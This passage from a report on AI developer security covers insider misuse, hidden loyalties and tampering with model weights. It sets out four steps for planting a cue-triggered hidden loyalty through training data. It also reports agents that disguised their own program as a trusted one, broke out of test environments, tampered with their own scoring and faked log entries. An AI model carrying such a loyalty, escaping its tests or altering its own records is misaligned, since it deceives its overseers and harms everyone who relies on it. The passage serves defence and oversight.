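To address this problem, Anthropic recommends that the industry's safeguards on automated research hold even against a chief executive. It expects this to require written rules for internal use, as well as compartmentalisation and monitoring that even the most privileged staff can't get around. Anthropic also plans to have AI search its development logs for worrying behaviour by people or models.

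Controls that work against engineers may fail against a chief executive. Suppose one employee in 200 would help a colleague misuse a model. If software picks a second person at random to approve each unusual request, a corrupt engineer has a 0.5% chance of getting a willing approver. A chief executive might be able to choose the approver, or replace people until somebody agrees. So at least one approver has to be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a member of an independent oversight body who understands the request.

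By contrast, Anthropic's formal security standard has come to cover fewer insiders. According to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The wider exclusion applied to all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state, which left the standard covering only the insiders least able to misuse the weights.

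The change has some justification, because stopping a skilled engineer who works with the weights every day is very hard, and it is better to admit that a standard doesn't do this than to imply that it does. An insider also had much less to gain from the models of 2025 than from today's. But if Anthropic builds a model that can automate research, it will have to make a large shift, from leaving its most trusted engineers out of the standard to restraining its own chief executive.

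### Tampering and hidden loyalties

An insider could also change a model instead of using or taking it. The most worrying version is a hidden loyalty, where a model works normally for nearly everyone but serves one person, company or government when it matters. Somebody with access to training might create one like this:

1. They write examples in which the model favours its secret master whenever a certain cue appears, such as a name or an odd phrase.
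2. They mix the examples into the training data, or give the finished model a short extra round of training.
3. Colleagues test the model without using the cue, and it behaves normally.
4. The developer releases it, and every customer gets the altered version.

Such a model might leave a vulnerability in software it writes for a particular ministry, or give a rival company slightly worse advice. If it also helped train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on.

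Testing is a weak defence because the testers don't know the cue. If the cue is one of a million possible phrases and they try 10,000, they have a 1% chance of finding it. They may do better by examining the training data or the model's internal workings for signs of the behaviour.

Security matters here because it protects the model's integrity, meaning that the model is what its developer intended, rather than its secrecy. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help, because the attacker is putting something in. One useful tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. The number changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file, so a developer can record it when training ends and check it each time a server loads the weights. This catches changes made after training but not poisoned training data, because then the model was already corrupted when the hash was recorded.

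In the July incident, an agent got OpenAI's download service to store the agent's own program under the name of a trusted one, so another computer requesting the trusted program could have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer did. Someone who did the same to a program that prepares training data could damage the next model without touching its weights. To prevent this, developers need to record where each piece of software and data came from and have a second person review changes to the training code.

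Training can also go wrong when nobody intends harm. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. To study the effect of such tasks, it deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally rewarded its research model for probing its surroundings. Controls on who may edit the weights would not have caught either problem, because both arose during permitted training.

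An altered model reaches every bank, hospital and government office that relies on it, whereas a stolen one harms the people the thief attacks. Protecting weights from tampering therefore matters even to customers who don't care whether a rival gets a copy. It also matters for open models, whose weights are already public. Users can check a published hash to confirm that their copy is the one the developer released. RAND's scale covers only theft, so a high rating on it is little evidence that a model is protected from tampering.

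Anthropic plans to search its development logs for training data and methods that don't match its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The constitution is public, which helps staff and outsiders recognise departures from it. But the logs must be stored where neither executives nor models can edit them. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter their own records, and METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the fakes it saw were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people.
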